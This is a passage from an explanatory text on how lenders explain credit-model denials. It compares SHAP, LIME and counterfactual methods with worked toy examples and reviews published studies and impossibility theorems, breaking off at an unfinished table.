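Both groups consist of people near the pass mark, so preferring references close to the approval standard does not settle the choice between them. Regulation B's first example method, which uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, looks more like the random group. Comparing an applicant with the similar group tends to hide problems that everyone in the group shares, in this case an account 30 or more days overdue.

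The table also lists length of credit history as the second-largest reason for the denial when this applicant is compared with the random group, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had designed their simulation so that, at high utilisation, a short credit history was less risky than a long one. The explanation was therefore right about the model, though it would look strange on a notice.

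### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP usually averages over many reference files. When the model's inputs are correlated, the lender has to decide how to fill in the values that the calculation treats as missing. Chen and colleagues compared the interventional method, which draws these values from all the reference files, with the observational method, which draws them only from files that match the applicant's known values.

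A reference group of 100 people might include 40 with a short history and 20 with high utilisation, of whom 16 have both. The toy model adds 4 when the two occur together, and the figures here cover only that part of the model. When only an applicant's short history is fixed, the interventional method uses the whole group's 20% rate of high utilisation, so the average effect is 0.8. The observational method uses the rate among the 40 people with short histories, 16 of whom have high utilisation, so the average is 1.6. After averaging over both orders of adding the features, the interventional method gives history 1.28 and utilisation 2.08, while the observational method gives them 0.88 and 2.48.

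The observational method can also attribute part of a score to an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds for each standard deviation of utilisation above the average and ignores the number of cards. If the two inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and an applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, the observational method attributes 0.6 to utilisation and 0.4 to the number of cards. The interventional method attributes 1 to utilisation and 0 to the number of cards, which is what an American notice needs.

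Chen and colleagues tested both ways of computing Shapley values on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the other. They concluded that loan applicants need explanations that are true to the model.

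The conclusion is right, but the experiment was almost certain to support it. In a logistic regression, the interventional value of an input is its coefficient times its difference from the average. When the researchers replace the input with the average, the log-odds fall by exactly that amount, so the test measured the same quantity that the interventional method used to rank the inputs.

Observational values are still useful for other purposes. If a model leaves out a protected characteristic but relies on inputs correlated with it, observational values can attribute part of a prediction to that characteristic, which helps the lender spot a possible proxy. They can also be useful in research on the causes of default, where it may not matter which of several correlated inputs a particular model used.

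The interventional method also has a weakness. It mixes values from different files, which can produce records that no applicant could have. Merging related inputs prevents contradictions within a factor, but different factors can still combine implausibly, and Sudjianto and Burakov did not check for this.

### What "exact" means for tree models

For a general model with hundreds of inputs, software can only estimate Shapley values by sampling. For tree models, however, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate the values exactly in a reasonable time, which makes it attractive to lenders that use boosted trees. But the results are exact only for a given way of filling in missing inputs.

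One widely used version of TreeSHAP needs no reference files. When it reaches a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. The result can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose the 100 people in the previous example are the training records. A tree that checks history first and a tree that checks utilisation first can both add 4 when the two problems occur together, and so give the same output for every applicant. TreeSHAP nevertheless explains them differently:

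| Method | Short history | High utilisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree that checks history first | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.36 |
| TreeSHAP, tree that checks utilisation first | 0.48 | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.28 | 2.08 | 3.36 |
| Observational, either tree | 0.88 | 2.48 | 3.36 |

All four rows are exact and have the right total. The first two differ because the software estimates how common high utilisation is among people with short histories in the first tree, and among everyone in the second. A lender can avoid this dependence on the tree's structure by giving TreeSHAP a fixed set of reference files. TreeSHAP then calculates the interventional values, which depend only on the model's outputs and the chosen references, though the lender still has to defend those references.

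Nair and colleagues have a more basic objection to tree models, whose output jumps at each threshold. Two applicants on opposite sides of a threshold can get different results no matter how similar they are. The researchers see no way to justify such a decision to the person refused. They admit that the jumps may be small when a model combines many trees, and the traditional scorecard, which sorts inputs into bands, has the same problem.

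### What the impossibility results rule out

Several theorems limit what any such method can do. Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem for methods that approximate a model with a simpler one. If an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of that type could achieve.

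In the toy model, that unavoidable error is 1. Take four applicants who are alike except that one has a short history, one has high utilisation, one has both and one has neither. For any formula that simply adds up points, the errors must satisfy

error (both) − error (history only) − error (utilisation only) + error (neither) = 4

so at least one of them is 1 or more in size. The equal-weight formula spreads the damage evenly and is off by exactly 1 for every file. LIME with a very small bandwidth is exact for the toy applicant and for anyone who differs in one factor, but off by 4 for people with a long history and low utilisation.

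The theorem does not apply when the model is linear, because one formula then fits everywhere. For other models, a lender should therefore state which files an explanation is meant to cover. The theorem concerns formulas that predict the model's output over a neighbourhood, so a statement about how an applicant differs from one reference can still be completely accurate.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result about Shapley values. Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to tell whether raising an input slightly would increase or decrease the model's output. The theorem applies under these conditions:

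- The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant and the reference. If the model is a sum of separate effects, each input gets what its own effect would get alone. SHAP meets both requirements.
- The input varies continuously, and at least some of the reference values lie outside the small range around the applicant that the question is about.
- The model could have almost any shape outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

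Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, its chance of recognising an increase and its chance of recognising a decrease add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

For example, suppose a model's only input is utilisation. The reference has utilisation of 20% and log-odds of −4, and the applicant has utilisation of 80% and log-odds of −1, so the attribution for utilisation is 3. In one such model, risk rises steadily from 20% to 80%. In another, the log-odds rise to 0 at 70% and then fall to −1 at 80%. Reducing utilisation to 75% would lower the applicant's risk in the first model and raise it in the second, but the attribution is 3 in both.

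The attribution is correct in both cases, since utilisation does account for the whole gap between the two people. The theorem shows that the attribution describes how the applicant compares with the reference, not how small changes near the applicant would affect the result. This is a stronger objection to using Shapley values as advice than to using them as a statement of reasons.

Some features of credit models also limit how well the theorem applies to them. Lenders often require a model's risk estimate to move in only one direction as an input rises, and Nair and colleagues did this for six of their ten inputs. This rules out the second model in the example, but not one that is flat around 80% and steep elsewhere, so an input could still get a large attribution even if small changes to it make no difference. Boosted trees don't strictly meet the third condition, because the theorem's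 proof uses models with sloping segments and trees have only steps, but the same example works with steps.

To test whether the bad cases behind their worst-case result were rare, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient. The sign of the attribution was misleading at least a quarter of the time. They also trained small neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all tests, while simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

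They propose running the model many times on inputs close to the applicant's and looking at the results. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, they calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Boosted trees have no such maximum rate, but a lender can read the trees' thresholds and test the model on each side of each one.

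Later work has looked for models whose local explanations are guaranteed to be informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers explanations that give the model's output and slope at one point. If the model could be any polynomial, such an explanation reveals nothing certain about how it classifies other cases, because for any possible set of answers, there is a polynomial that fits. If the slope can change only gradually, the explanation carries information about nearby cases. This result is little help with boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps and has zero slope everywhere else.

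João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang make a different criticism of Shapley values in *Explainability Is Not a Game*. They call an input irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the minimal sufficient reasons for that decision. They constructed simple models in which SHAP assigned more importance to irrelevant inputs than to relevant ones.

In a milder, hypothetical case, a lender denies anyone who has a bankruptcy, and also anyone who has both late payments and high utilisation. An applicant has a bankruptcy, late payments and low utilisation. The bankruptcy alone guarantees the denial, and the late payments are irrelevant because the second rule also requires high utilisation. If the output is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, and all eight possible combinations of the three factors are used as references, the Shapley values are 0.42 for the bankruptcy, 0.04 for the late payments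 and −0.08 for utilisation. A notice that listed every factor with a positive value would wrongly include the late payments.

The late payments get a nonzero Shapley value because some of the references have high utilisation, and late payments would matter for them. With a single reference who has none of the three problems, the late payments get 0 and the bankruptcy gets 1. With an approved reference who has high utilisation, the late payments get 0.33. The counterexample is therefore a serious objection to averaging over every possible file, but a suitable reference avoids it here. Marques-Silva and Huang, in later work with Olivier Létoffé, kept Shapley's formula and changed the quantities that go into it, which also suggests that the formula itself is not the main problem.

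When a lender retrains a model that has two strongly correlated inputs, such as inquiries over 12 months and inquiries over 24 months, the new model may be equally accurate but rely more on the other input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the most recent result, proves that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows whichever input the current model relies on more, so it changes when the model does. A stable ranking must stay the same, and a complete one may not leave the two inputs tied. Lean, a program for checking proofs, has confirmed the four-line argument.

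American law favours faithfulness in this conflict by requiring the reasons to describe the model that made the decision. Two people with identical files who apply a month apart could receive different but accurate reasons if the lender retrained its model in between. A lender that wanted more stable reasons could merge the two inputs into a single factor, "recent inquiries", but would lose the distinction between them.

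## How have explanation tools done in tests on lending data?

A lender that has chosen a reference profile still needs to know whether its software picks out factors that affect its model. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues from FinRegLab and Stanford University tested this with American credit files, giving commercial and open-source tools the same models and the same denied applicants. The best tools did much better than choosing inputs at random, while the worst did no better.

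### Four models and 3,000 denials

The data came from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus. The researchers took people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and recorded whether they had a serious card delinquency, a card charge-off or a bankruptcy within 24 months of opening a card. About 15% did. Each file had 652 inputs.

The researchers built two "simple" models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, from 44 inputs chosen by a selection algorithm. Their two "complex" models, boosted trees and a larger neural network, used all 652 inputs. The complex models were better at telling defaulters from other borrowers. The boosted trees rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

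The cutoff was a default probability of 10%, as in the toy model. The researchers drew 3,000 applicants at random from those the boosted trees put above the cutoff. They then used each tool to identify four inputs that drove each denial, because notices typically give four reasons.

Five companies supplied lists, and the researchers produced four more with open-source software. Three of the nine tools used LIME and six used SHAP. Four of the SHAP tools chose the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values, which are the inputs that raised the applicant's estimated risk the most. The other two chose the inputs with the largest values, positive or negative.

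### Do similar applicants also get denied?

In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers matched each denied applicant with the other person whose values on the four named inputs were most similar. They then checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four inputs account for the denial, the model should usually deny the matched person too.

In the perturbation test, they changed the four named inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the estimated default probability fell. They also ran both tests with four randomly chosen inputs. The table gives the average for each type of tool, with the range across tools in brackets where it matters most.

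| Model | How the tool chose the inputs | Look-alikes approved | Change in default probability, in percentage points | Applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Largest positive Shapley values | 4% (3–6%) | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% (20–42%) | +1 | 3% |
| Complex | Random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Largest positive Shapley values | 9% (3–17%) | −7 | 9% |
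| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% (16–21%) | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive Shapley values did much better than the others. Among people who resembled a denied applicant on the inputs these tools named, the model approved at most 6%. For the worst LIME tool, the approval rate was 42%, higher than the 33% for inputs chosen at random. The commercial tools were no better as a group than the free ones, so the choice of method mattered more than who implemented it.

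The SHAP tools that ignored the sign of the Shapley values did much worse than those that used it. The published averages imply that the model approved roughly 19% of their look-alikes, and the worse of the two had 24%. Blattner and colleagues do not explain why, but it is probably because these tools can pick out a feature that helped the applicant.

Suppose a denied applicant's Shapley values are +1.4 for delinquencies, +0.9 for inquiries, +0.6 for utilisation and −1.6 for a long credit history. A tool that ranks by absolute value will put the long history first, although it lowered the estimated risk. Many other people with long histories are safe borrowers, so the model will approve more of the applicants who share the top-ranked features. A denial notice that listed the long history would give a false reason.

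The perturbation test supports this explanation. On the logistic regression, changing the inputs that one of these tools identified raised the average default probability by 8 percentage points. The main version of the test makes as many changes as possible, even unfavourable ones, and an input that already helps the applicant may have little room to improve.

Two of the three LIME tools also ranked inputs by absolute value, so the comparison is partly unfair to LIME. But this can't fully explain LIME's weaker results, because even the best LIME tool had 20% of look-alikes approved. Another cause may be that LIME creates artificial files by varying every input at random. A typical artificial file could differ from the applicant's on several hundred of the 652 inputs, and a formula fitted to such files may be a poor guide to how the model behaves near the applicant. This matters less for a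 logistic regression, whose log-odds follow the same linear formula everywhere, and LIME did better on that model.

### What each test can miss

The nearest-neighbour test uses real applicants, which avoids impossible combinations of inputs. But applicants who are alike on one input tend to be alike on others correlated with it. A tool that wrongly named an input the model never uses could still do well if that input is correlated with one the model does use.

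Changing the named input in the model exposes this mistake, because changing an input the model doesn't use has no effect. The researchers also compared each named input with the input most closely correlated with it. On the complex models, changing the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values always lowered the estimated risk by more than changing their closest correlates did. Changing the inputs LIME chose did so only 56% of the time. This comparison is probably the study's best evidence that the leading tools describe the model itself and not just patterns in the data.

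The two tests can also give conflicting results for a correct explanation. If all sixteen files in the toy model were equally common, the lender would deny two of the three other files that share the toy applicant's short history and high utilisation. It would approve all three of the other files that share the delinquency and the many inquiries. Naming history and utilisation therefore scores better on the nearest-neighbour test. But removing those two factors lowers the log-odds by only 4, while removing the delinquency and the inquiries lowers them by 5.5, so naming the second pair scores better on the perturbation test.

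The logistic regression gave a similar result. The tools that used positive Shapley values did better on look-alikes, but changing the inputs LIME chose lowered the estimated risk by 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for the inputs those tools chose. This may be because the perturbation test, like PGI, favours inputs with large coefficients, which LIME is more likely than SHAP to choose.

### Why changing four factors rarely led to approval

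On the complex models, changing the four inputs identified with the best tool led to approval for at most 15% of the applicants. With the leading tools, changing the inputs lowered the predicted probability of default by an average of only about a sixth of the standard deviation of the predictions for the 3,000 applicants.

This does not show that the tools named the wrong factors. The researchers chose denied applicants at random, so many were well above the cutoff, and the researchers kept every change within the range of values in the data. A model with hundreds of inputs may also give each one so little weight that even the four largest contributions are small. A list of those four can then be faithful but cover only a minor part of the reasons for a denial.

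Related inputs make the effect look smaller than it is. A complex model may count mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs. If a tester clears only the 60-day record, the other two still count against the applicant, and the altered file may make no sense. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a lender should interpret each named input together with those correlated with it. A more direct solution is to merge related inputs before computing the attributions, as the Wells Fargo procedure does, but Blattner and colleagues did not test this.

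The 15% limit also applies only to the complex models the researchers built themselves. On the logistic regression, the best tool reached 32%. Four of the companies also built models, and changing the four named inputs in those models won approval for 11% to 38% of applicants.

### Do different tools give the same reasons?

The researchers also compared the lists of reasons that different tools gave for the same applicant and model. The table shows the average number of reasons, out of four, that two tools of the same type had in common. The first column of numbers counts only identical inputs as matches. The others count any two inputs in the same category, using either 14 descriptive categories, such as "credit utilisation" or "severe delinquency", or four broad loan types.

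| Model and type of tool | Same input | Same description | Same loan type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, positive Shapley values | 2.38 | 2.71 | 3.17 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 1.14 | 2.64 | 3.60 |
| Complex, positive Shapley values | 1.79 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| Complex, LIME | 0.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Even the tools that did best on both tests of the complex models shared fewer than two inputs out of four. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same person substantially different notices, depending on which of these tools each used.

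Blattner and colleagues' figures show that most of the disagreement between the leading tools disappears only when related inputs are grouped into the broadest categories, so the result is less encouraging than they suggest. Grouping inputs by description raises the overlap on the complex models from 1.79 to 2.25, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping them by loan type removes more than half, but "credit card" or "mortgage" would be far too vague a reason for denial. With only four loan types, tools can also agree largely by chance. By this measure, LIME was the most consistent method on the logistic regression.

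Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, since the tools can use different reference profiles. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because two tools can share the same flaw. It is stronger evidence when one tool is known to be good, but the strong and weak tools' lists had little in common.

The same tool also listed different inputs when the model changed. For tools using positive Shapley values, the lists of reasons for the boosted trees and the larger neural network overlapped by only 30%. Both lists could be correct, since the two models may have relied on different inputs.

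### Finding a route to approval

In a separate task, the companies had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within 12 months. The researchers told them which inputs could change in that time, in which direction, and how much those inputs usually changed in a year.

One company took four changeable inputs with large Shapley values and moved them by equal steps until the model approved the applicant. Another looked for a group of approved applicants whose position seemed attainable, then gave the denied applicant that group's median values. Others used algorithms that searched for the smallest change that would lead to approval. The table shows the average results.

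| Model | Changes per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes larger than any in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages for the complex models combine results from tools that worked very differently. One tool got 98% of applicants approved by the boosted trees, but it changed an average of 235 inputs to do so. Another kept to four changes and succeeded for 7%. On the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

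These results aren't evidence against using the tools to give reasons for a denial. For the boosted trees, a tool's route to approval typically shared only one input with the four reasons it had given for the same denial, and for 37% of applicants it shared none. The two can differ because the largest contribution to a denial may come from something that cannot change within a year, such as an old default. Two companies' routes through the boosted-tree model had even less in common, sharing no inputs for 88% of applicants.

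Some routes to approval may also have been easier or harder than they looked, because the companies did not know which inputs tend to change together. An applicant who pays down a card will usually improve several inputs at once, which makes approval easier than it appeared in the test. But someone who borrows elsewhere to pay off the card may gain very little.

### What the researchers could not check

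FinRegLab concluded that some tools can reliably identify important features even in complex models. That reasonably describes how those tools compared with random and correlated inputs, but the study has no list of correct reasons to check their explanations against. A tool could beat random inputs on every test and still leave out a principal reason.

A lender can run a stricter test on the logistic regression. Once it has chosen a reference profile, it can calculate the true contributions and check whether a tool identifies the four largest. A tool that passes could still fail on a complex model.

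The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. As a result, the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to combine these inputs or notice odd results, and nobody could turn the tools' output into the phrases used on a notice. The study therefore covers only the first of the two stages where errors can enter.

The researchers also did not test and revise their models repeatedly, as a lender would. A lender's model may have fewer redundant inputs, which would probably make the tools agree more often, but the study can't show by how much.

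Other researchers have applied the same methods to loans without testing them in this way. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Ye and Chen (2025) trained three models on about 113,000 records from the peer-to-peer lender Prosper. They argue that SHAP and LIME can make a neural network as explainable as a simpler model, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the fidelity or stability of the explanations. Their example shows only that these tools can produce explanations for a neural network, which was already known.

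### Simulated loans with a known ranking

Researchers can get round the lack of a correct answer by generating synthetic data. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), Alonso and Carbó, two economists at the Spanish central bank, generated 250 datasets, each with 50,000 to 150,000 imaginary borrowers, about 70 inputs and a default rate of 3% to 7%.

The researchers controlled how useful each input was for predicting default. An input was most useful if its values for defaulters hardly overlapped with its values for everyone else. They then made inputs less useful by adding random noise, moving some values to the wrong borrowers, and deleting others. For each input, they added up the amounts of overlap, noise, misplacement and missing data, and ranked the input with the lowest total first.

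Next, they trained boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset. They ranked the inputs with SHAP, averaged over all borrowers, and with permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among the borrowers and records how much the model's accuracy falls. They compared each ranking with the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The version of the scale in the table gives the top ten inputs 78% of the weight.

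| Model | SHAP, average (range) | Permutation importance, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.66 (0.34–0.87) | 0.56 (0.30–0.78) |
| Neural network | 0.56 (0.32–0.73) | 0.56 (0.31–0.72) |

A random ordering of 70 inputs would score about 0.19, so both methods recovered a good part of the true ranking. SHAP was clearly better on boosted trees, but the two methods did not differ significantly on neural networks. Because the scores ranged widely, a good average is a poor guide to how a method will do on a particular lender's data.

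Individual rankings could still be badly wrong near the top. In one dataset with 76 inputs, SHAP correctly put the most important input first but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), a shorter article by the same economists, gives another example with 40 inputs, in which the ten most important had a correlation of 0.4. SHAP ranked the second most important input 3rd and the third most important 8th, so a list of the top four would have omitted the latter.

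The known ranking describes the data, not the model, so these mismatches may not be errors by SHAP. If a model relied more on the tenth most useful input than on the second, a faithful explanation would reflect that and score worse on this test. The neural networks predicted default less accurately than the boosted trees, and their explanations also matched the true ranking less well. Alonso and Carbó suggest that the lower accuracy may have caused the weaker match. The explanations could still have been equally faithful to both models.

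Some of the mismatches in the Spanish test could therefore come from errors in the models. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, model errors rarely changed the main reason for a denial, but how often this happens will depend on the data and the model's quality.

The true ranking is also partly a convention, because adding up the four amounts treats an increase in missing values as equivalent to the same increase in overlap, and there is no reason to expect the two to affect a model equally. Most of the simulated inputs were nearly uncorrelated, unlike those in real credit files, which probably made the task easier. The rankings are also averages over all borrowers, so even a perfect score would not show that SHAP gives the right four reasons for one person's denial.

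### Do the reasons stay the same?

Stability tests don't require a correct answer. They check whether an explanation stays the same when something changes that ought not to matter.

Running an explanation tool twice on the same applicant and model shows whether its explanations are stable, since any difference must come from the tool. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of how much LIME's explanations vary between runs and tries them on credit-risk data. A lender can use such measures to decide whether LIME is stable enough to produce reasons at all. But stability is little evidence of faithfulness, because a tool that listed credit utilisation as the reason for every denial would be perfectly stable.

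More recent results also suggest that stability depends on the data and the model as well as the method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of explanations, with higher scores being better, on datasets in which one outcome was much less common than the other. For four tree-based models, LIME scored between 0.64 and 0.79 on a public dataset of German loans, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 on data about telephone customers. SHAP scored higher than LIME throughout. Random forests had the most stable LIME explanations on both datasets, and one of the boosted models had the least stable on the loan data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rare defaults, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

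Results from retraining are harder to interpret because retraining also changes the model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random choices made in training, and were almost equally accurate. For each model, the researchers ranked 79 inputs by the total size of their Shapley values over all customers.

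The top of the ranking was very stable. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month came second in 93. Fourth place varied more, going to the latest payment in 49 models, the latest bill in 39, and other inputs in 12. In the middle of the ranking, one input took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st.

A standard measure of agreement between rankings gave 0.98 out of 1 for all 100 models. The ranking as a whole therefore seems stable, but this figure doesn't show shifts that could change a list of four reasons. The study also ranked inputs only across all customers. An input ranked 30th overall can be the main reason for one person's denial, so individual notices might be less stable than the top of this ranking suggests.

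How the researchers coded the data may have added to the instability. They split each month's repayment status into several yes-or-no inputs, such as "two months late in August". The input that moved most in the ranking was one of these, and two models could easily divide the same information differently among such inputs. A lender that merged these inputs into one factor for repayment history would probably get a steadier ranking.

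Lin and Wang suggest that if an input ranks near the top but its rank is unstable, a lender should examine it more closely before using it in an explanation to customers. That is sensible, but the lender still has to report the input if it was a main factor in the model's denial.

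## Do accurate reasons tell an applicant what to change?

A notice can correctly list the largest contributions to a denial and still be bad advice. Suppose the toy lender gives only two reasons and ranks factors by their Shapley values, measured against a spotless applicant. The notice will list the delinquency and the inquiries, because utilisation and the short history each get only half of their joint effect. The table shows what happens if the applicant, whose default probability is 82%, fixes some of these problems and reapplies.

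| What the applicant fixes | Log-odds | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | −1.5 | 18% | deny |
| Inquiries | −1 | 27% | deny |
| Delinquency and inquiries | −4 | 1.8% | approve |
| Utilisation | −2.5 | 7.6% | approve |

An applicant who fixes only one of the two problems listed on the notice will be denied again. Fixing both would get her approved, but the notice doesn't include that requirement. Paying down her card would also have been enough, but that isn't on the notice either.

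*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines explanations that language models write for refused requests, describes a similar problem in welfare benefits. An applicant who learns of only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again, losing time and benefits. The paper recommends naming every reason or saying that more than one applies. A lender could easily add a sentence saying so.

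The omission also matters to an applicant who has nothing to fix but whose utilisation figure was misreported. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this notice would give her no reason to check the figure.

If a lender ranks factors by how much changing each one alone would help, utilisation and the short history come first. But when an applicant has two problems and either one triggers the same penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking misses both. Shapley values would split the penalty between them. A lender has to test combinations of changes to find the remedy in every case.

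### How to find a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations come from searching for a change to the application that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This assumes that everything else in the file stays the same.

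To find the closest altered record x′, their software minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, y′ is the output the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the two records. The software raises λ step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the output is close enough. The distance they suggest is

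d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| ÷ the input's median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation measures how much an input varies between people. For income, it is the median of everyone's distance from the median income. Dividing each input's change by it lets a widely varying input change a lot without moving the record far. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones favours records that differ in only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

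This search follows the model's slope, so it suits neural networks but not boosted trees, whose thresholds a lender has to search instead.

A counterfactual is exactly true of the model if the altered record gets the other decision, and it is worth checking that it does. In a test on diabetes data, Wachter and colleagues looked for records with a risk score of 0.5 and got records that scored 0.51, which could fall on the wrong side of a strict cutoff.

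### Why there are so many true answers

The toy applicant has three counterfactuals with no unnecessary changes: a longer history, lower utilisation, or no delinquency together with few inquiries. Each removes both of the sufficient reasons for her denial. All three are true, and only the distance measure determines which is "closest".

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the suggested changes depend on this distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, admission test score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distances, the search produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the distance measure above, the grade average stayed the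 same and the test score rose to 34.9.

For both black students in the published examples, the closest valid record also changed the student's race to white, showing that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depends on. A lender that looked only for changes an applicant could make would never report a dependence on race. This is a serious drawback in a notice that Congress intended partly to guard against discrimination.

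Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the closest one may involve something they cannot change. That helps applicants, but each extra counterfactual also reveals a little more of the model, so lenders that want to keep their models secret have a reason to give few.

### From a credit file to a person's life

A change that works in the model may not be one that anybody can make. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the usefulness of both kinds of explanation rests on four assumptions:

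- Changing an input corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The training data show how a change in one input compares with a change in another.
- The lender can ignore the rest of the applicant's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each input in a consistent direction, and gives only a yes or a no.

Their main example against the first assumption is a model that uses income and length of employment. For illustration, suppose a lender approves anyone whose income in thousands of dollars, plus twice their years in their current job, is at least 60. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 56. It would be accurate to tell her that $4,000 more income would get her approved. But if she takes a new job at $54,000, her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls to 54. If she instead stays another year and gets a $2,000 raise,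 she scores 60 and is approved.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats inputs as independent. They defended this partly by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly by arguing that counterfactuals can be used to find mistakes in the data. The second defence is a good one, because correcting a mistyped income does not change anyone's length of employment. Assuming that everything else stays the same is reasonable for errors even when it is unreasonable for actions. Experts who discussed counterfactuals in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study on explanations under the GDPR, were similarly divided. One valued them because they let consumers verify their data, while another felt that a counterfactual nobody could act on hardly matched the idea of an explanation.

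The second assumption fails because lenders can learn little from variation among borrowers about how hard a change would be for any one of them. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. The two could give the same person different advice, and neither would know whether she could find better-paid work or what other plans she had. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance, for example, is unlikely to stay in her current one to improve a credit score.

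A lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues call this a privacy disaster.

Treating a loan decision as yes or no also lets the lender choose which interest rate a counterfactual aims for, and the lender could pick the most profitable one. A counterfactual that leads to a high-interest loan may be useless to an applicant who would accept only a low rate, and the changes needed for the two loans can be quite different. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose at least how they generate their explanations, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest.

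### Advice that expires

Many of these changes take months, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could use the old model for that applicant's next application, or promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated changes within a fixed period. Researchers have also looked for advice that is likely to still work after the model is updated. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) addresses this problem.

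Applicants who follow the advice can make the old model obsolete. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives the example of tools that submit code automatically every day, which make a programmer look more active without improving their skills. If enough applicants use such a tool, activity stops predicting skill, and a retrained model may stop rewarding it. The paper finds that ordinary counterfactuals often fail this way because they can recommend changing inputs that do not cause the outcome.

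The same could happen in credit if borrowers learned to improve their credit files without becoming more likely to repay. The contractual promise could then oblige a lender to lend to people whose risk had not fallen, so the lender has a legitimate reason not to make it.

### How often are the listed reasons a dead end?

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often lists of important inputs point to something that would help. They define the responsiveness of an input as

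number of allowed changes to that input that bring approval ÷ number of allowed changes to that input

For example, a person with three loans could reduce them to two, one or none. If the model would approve her with two or none but not with one, the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it. The rules for allowed changes also cover side effects, so adding five years to an account history also adds five years to the applicant's age.

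The researchers trained models on three public datasets and produced a list of up to four inputs for every denied applicant. The table shows how many denied applicants had any route to approval, and how many of the SHAP and LIME lists contained no input that could lead to approval if changed alone.

| Data and model | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No route | SHAP list has no input that works alone | LIME list has no input that works alone |
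|---|---|---|---|---|---|
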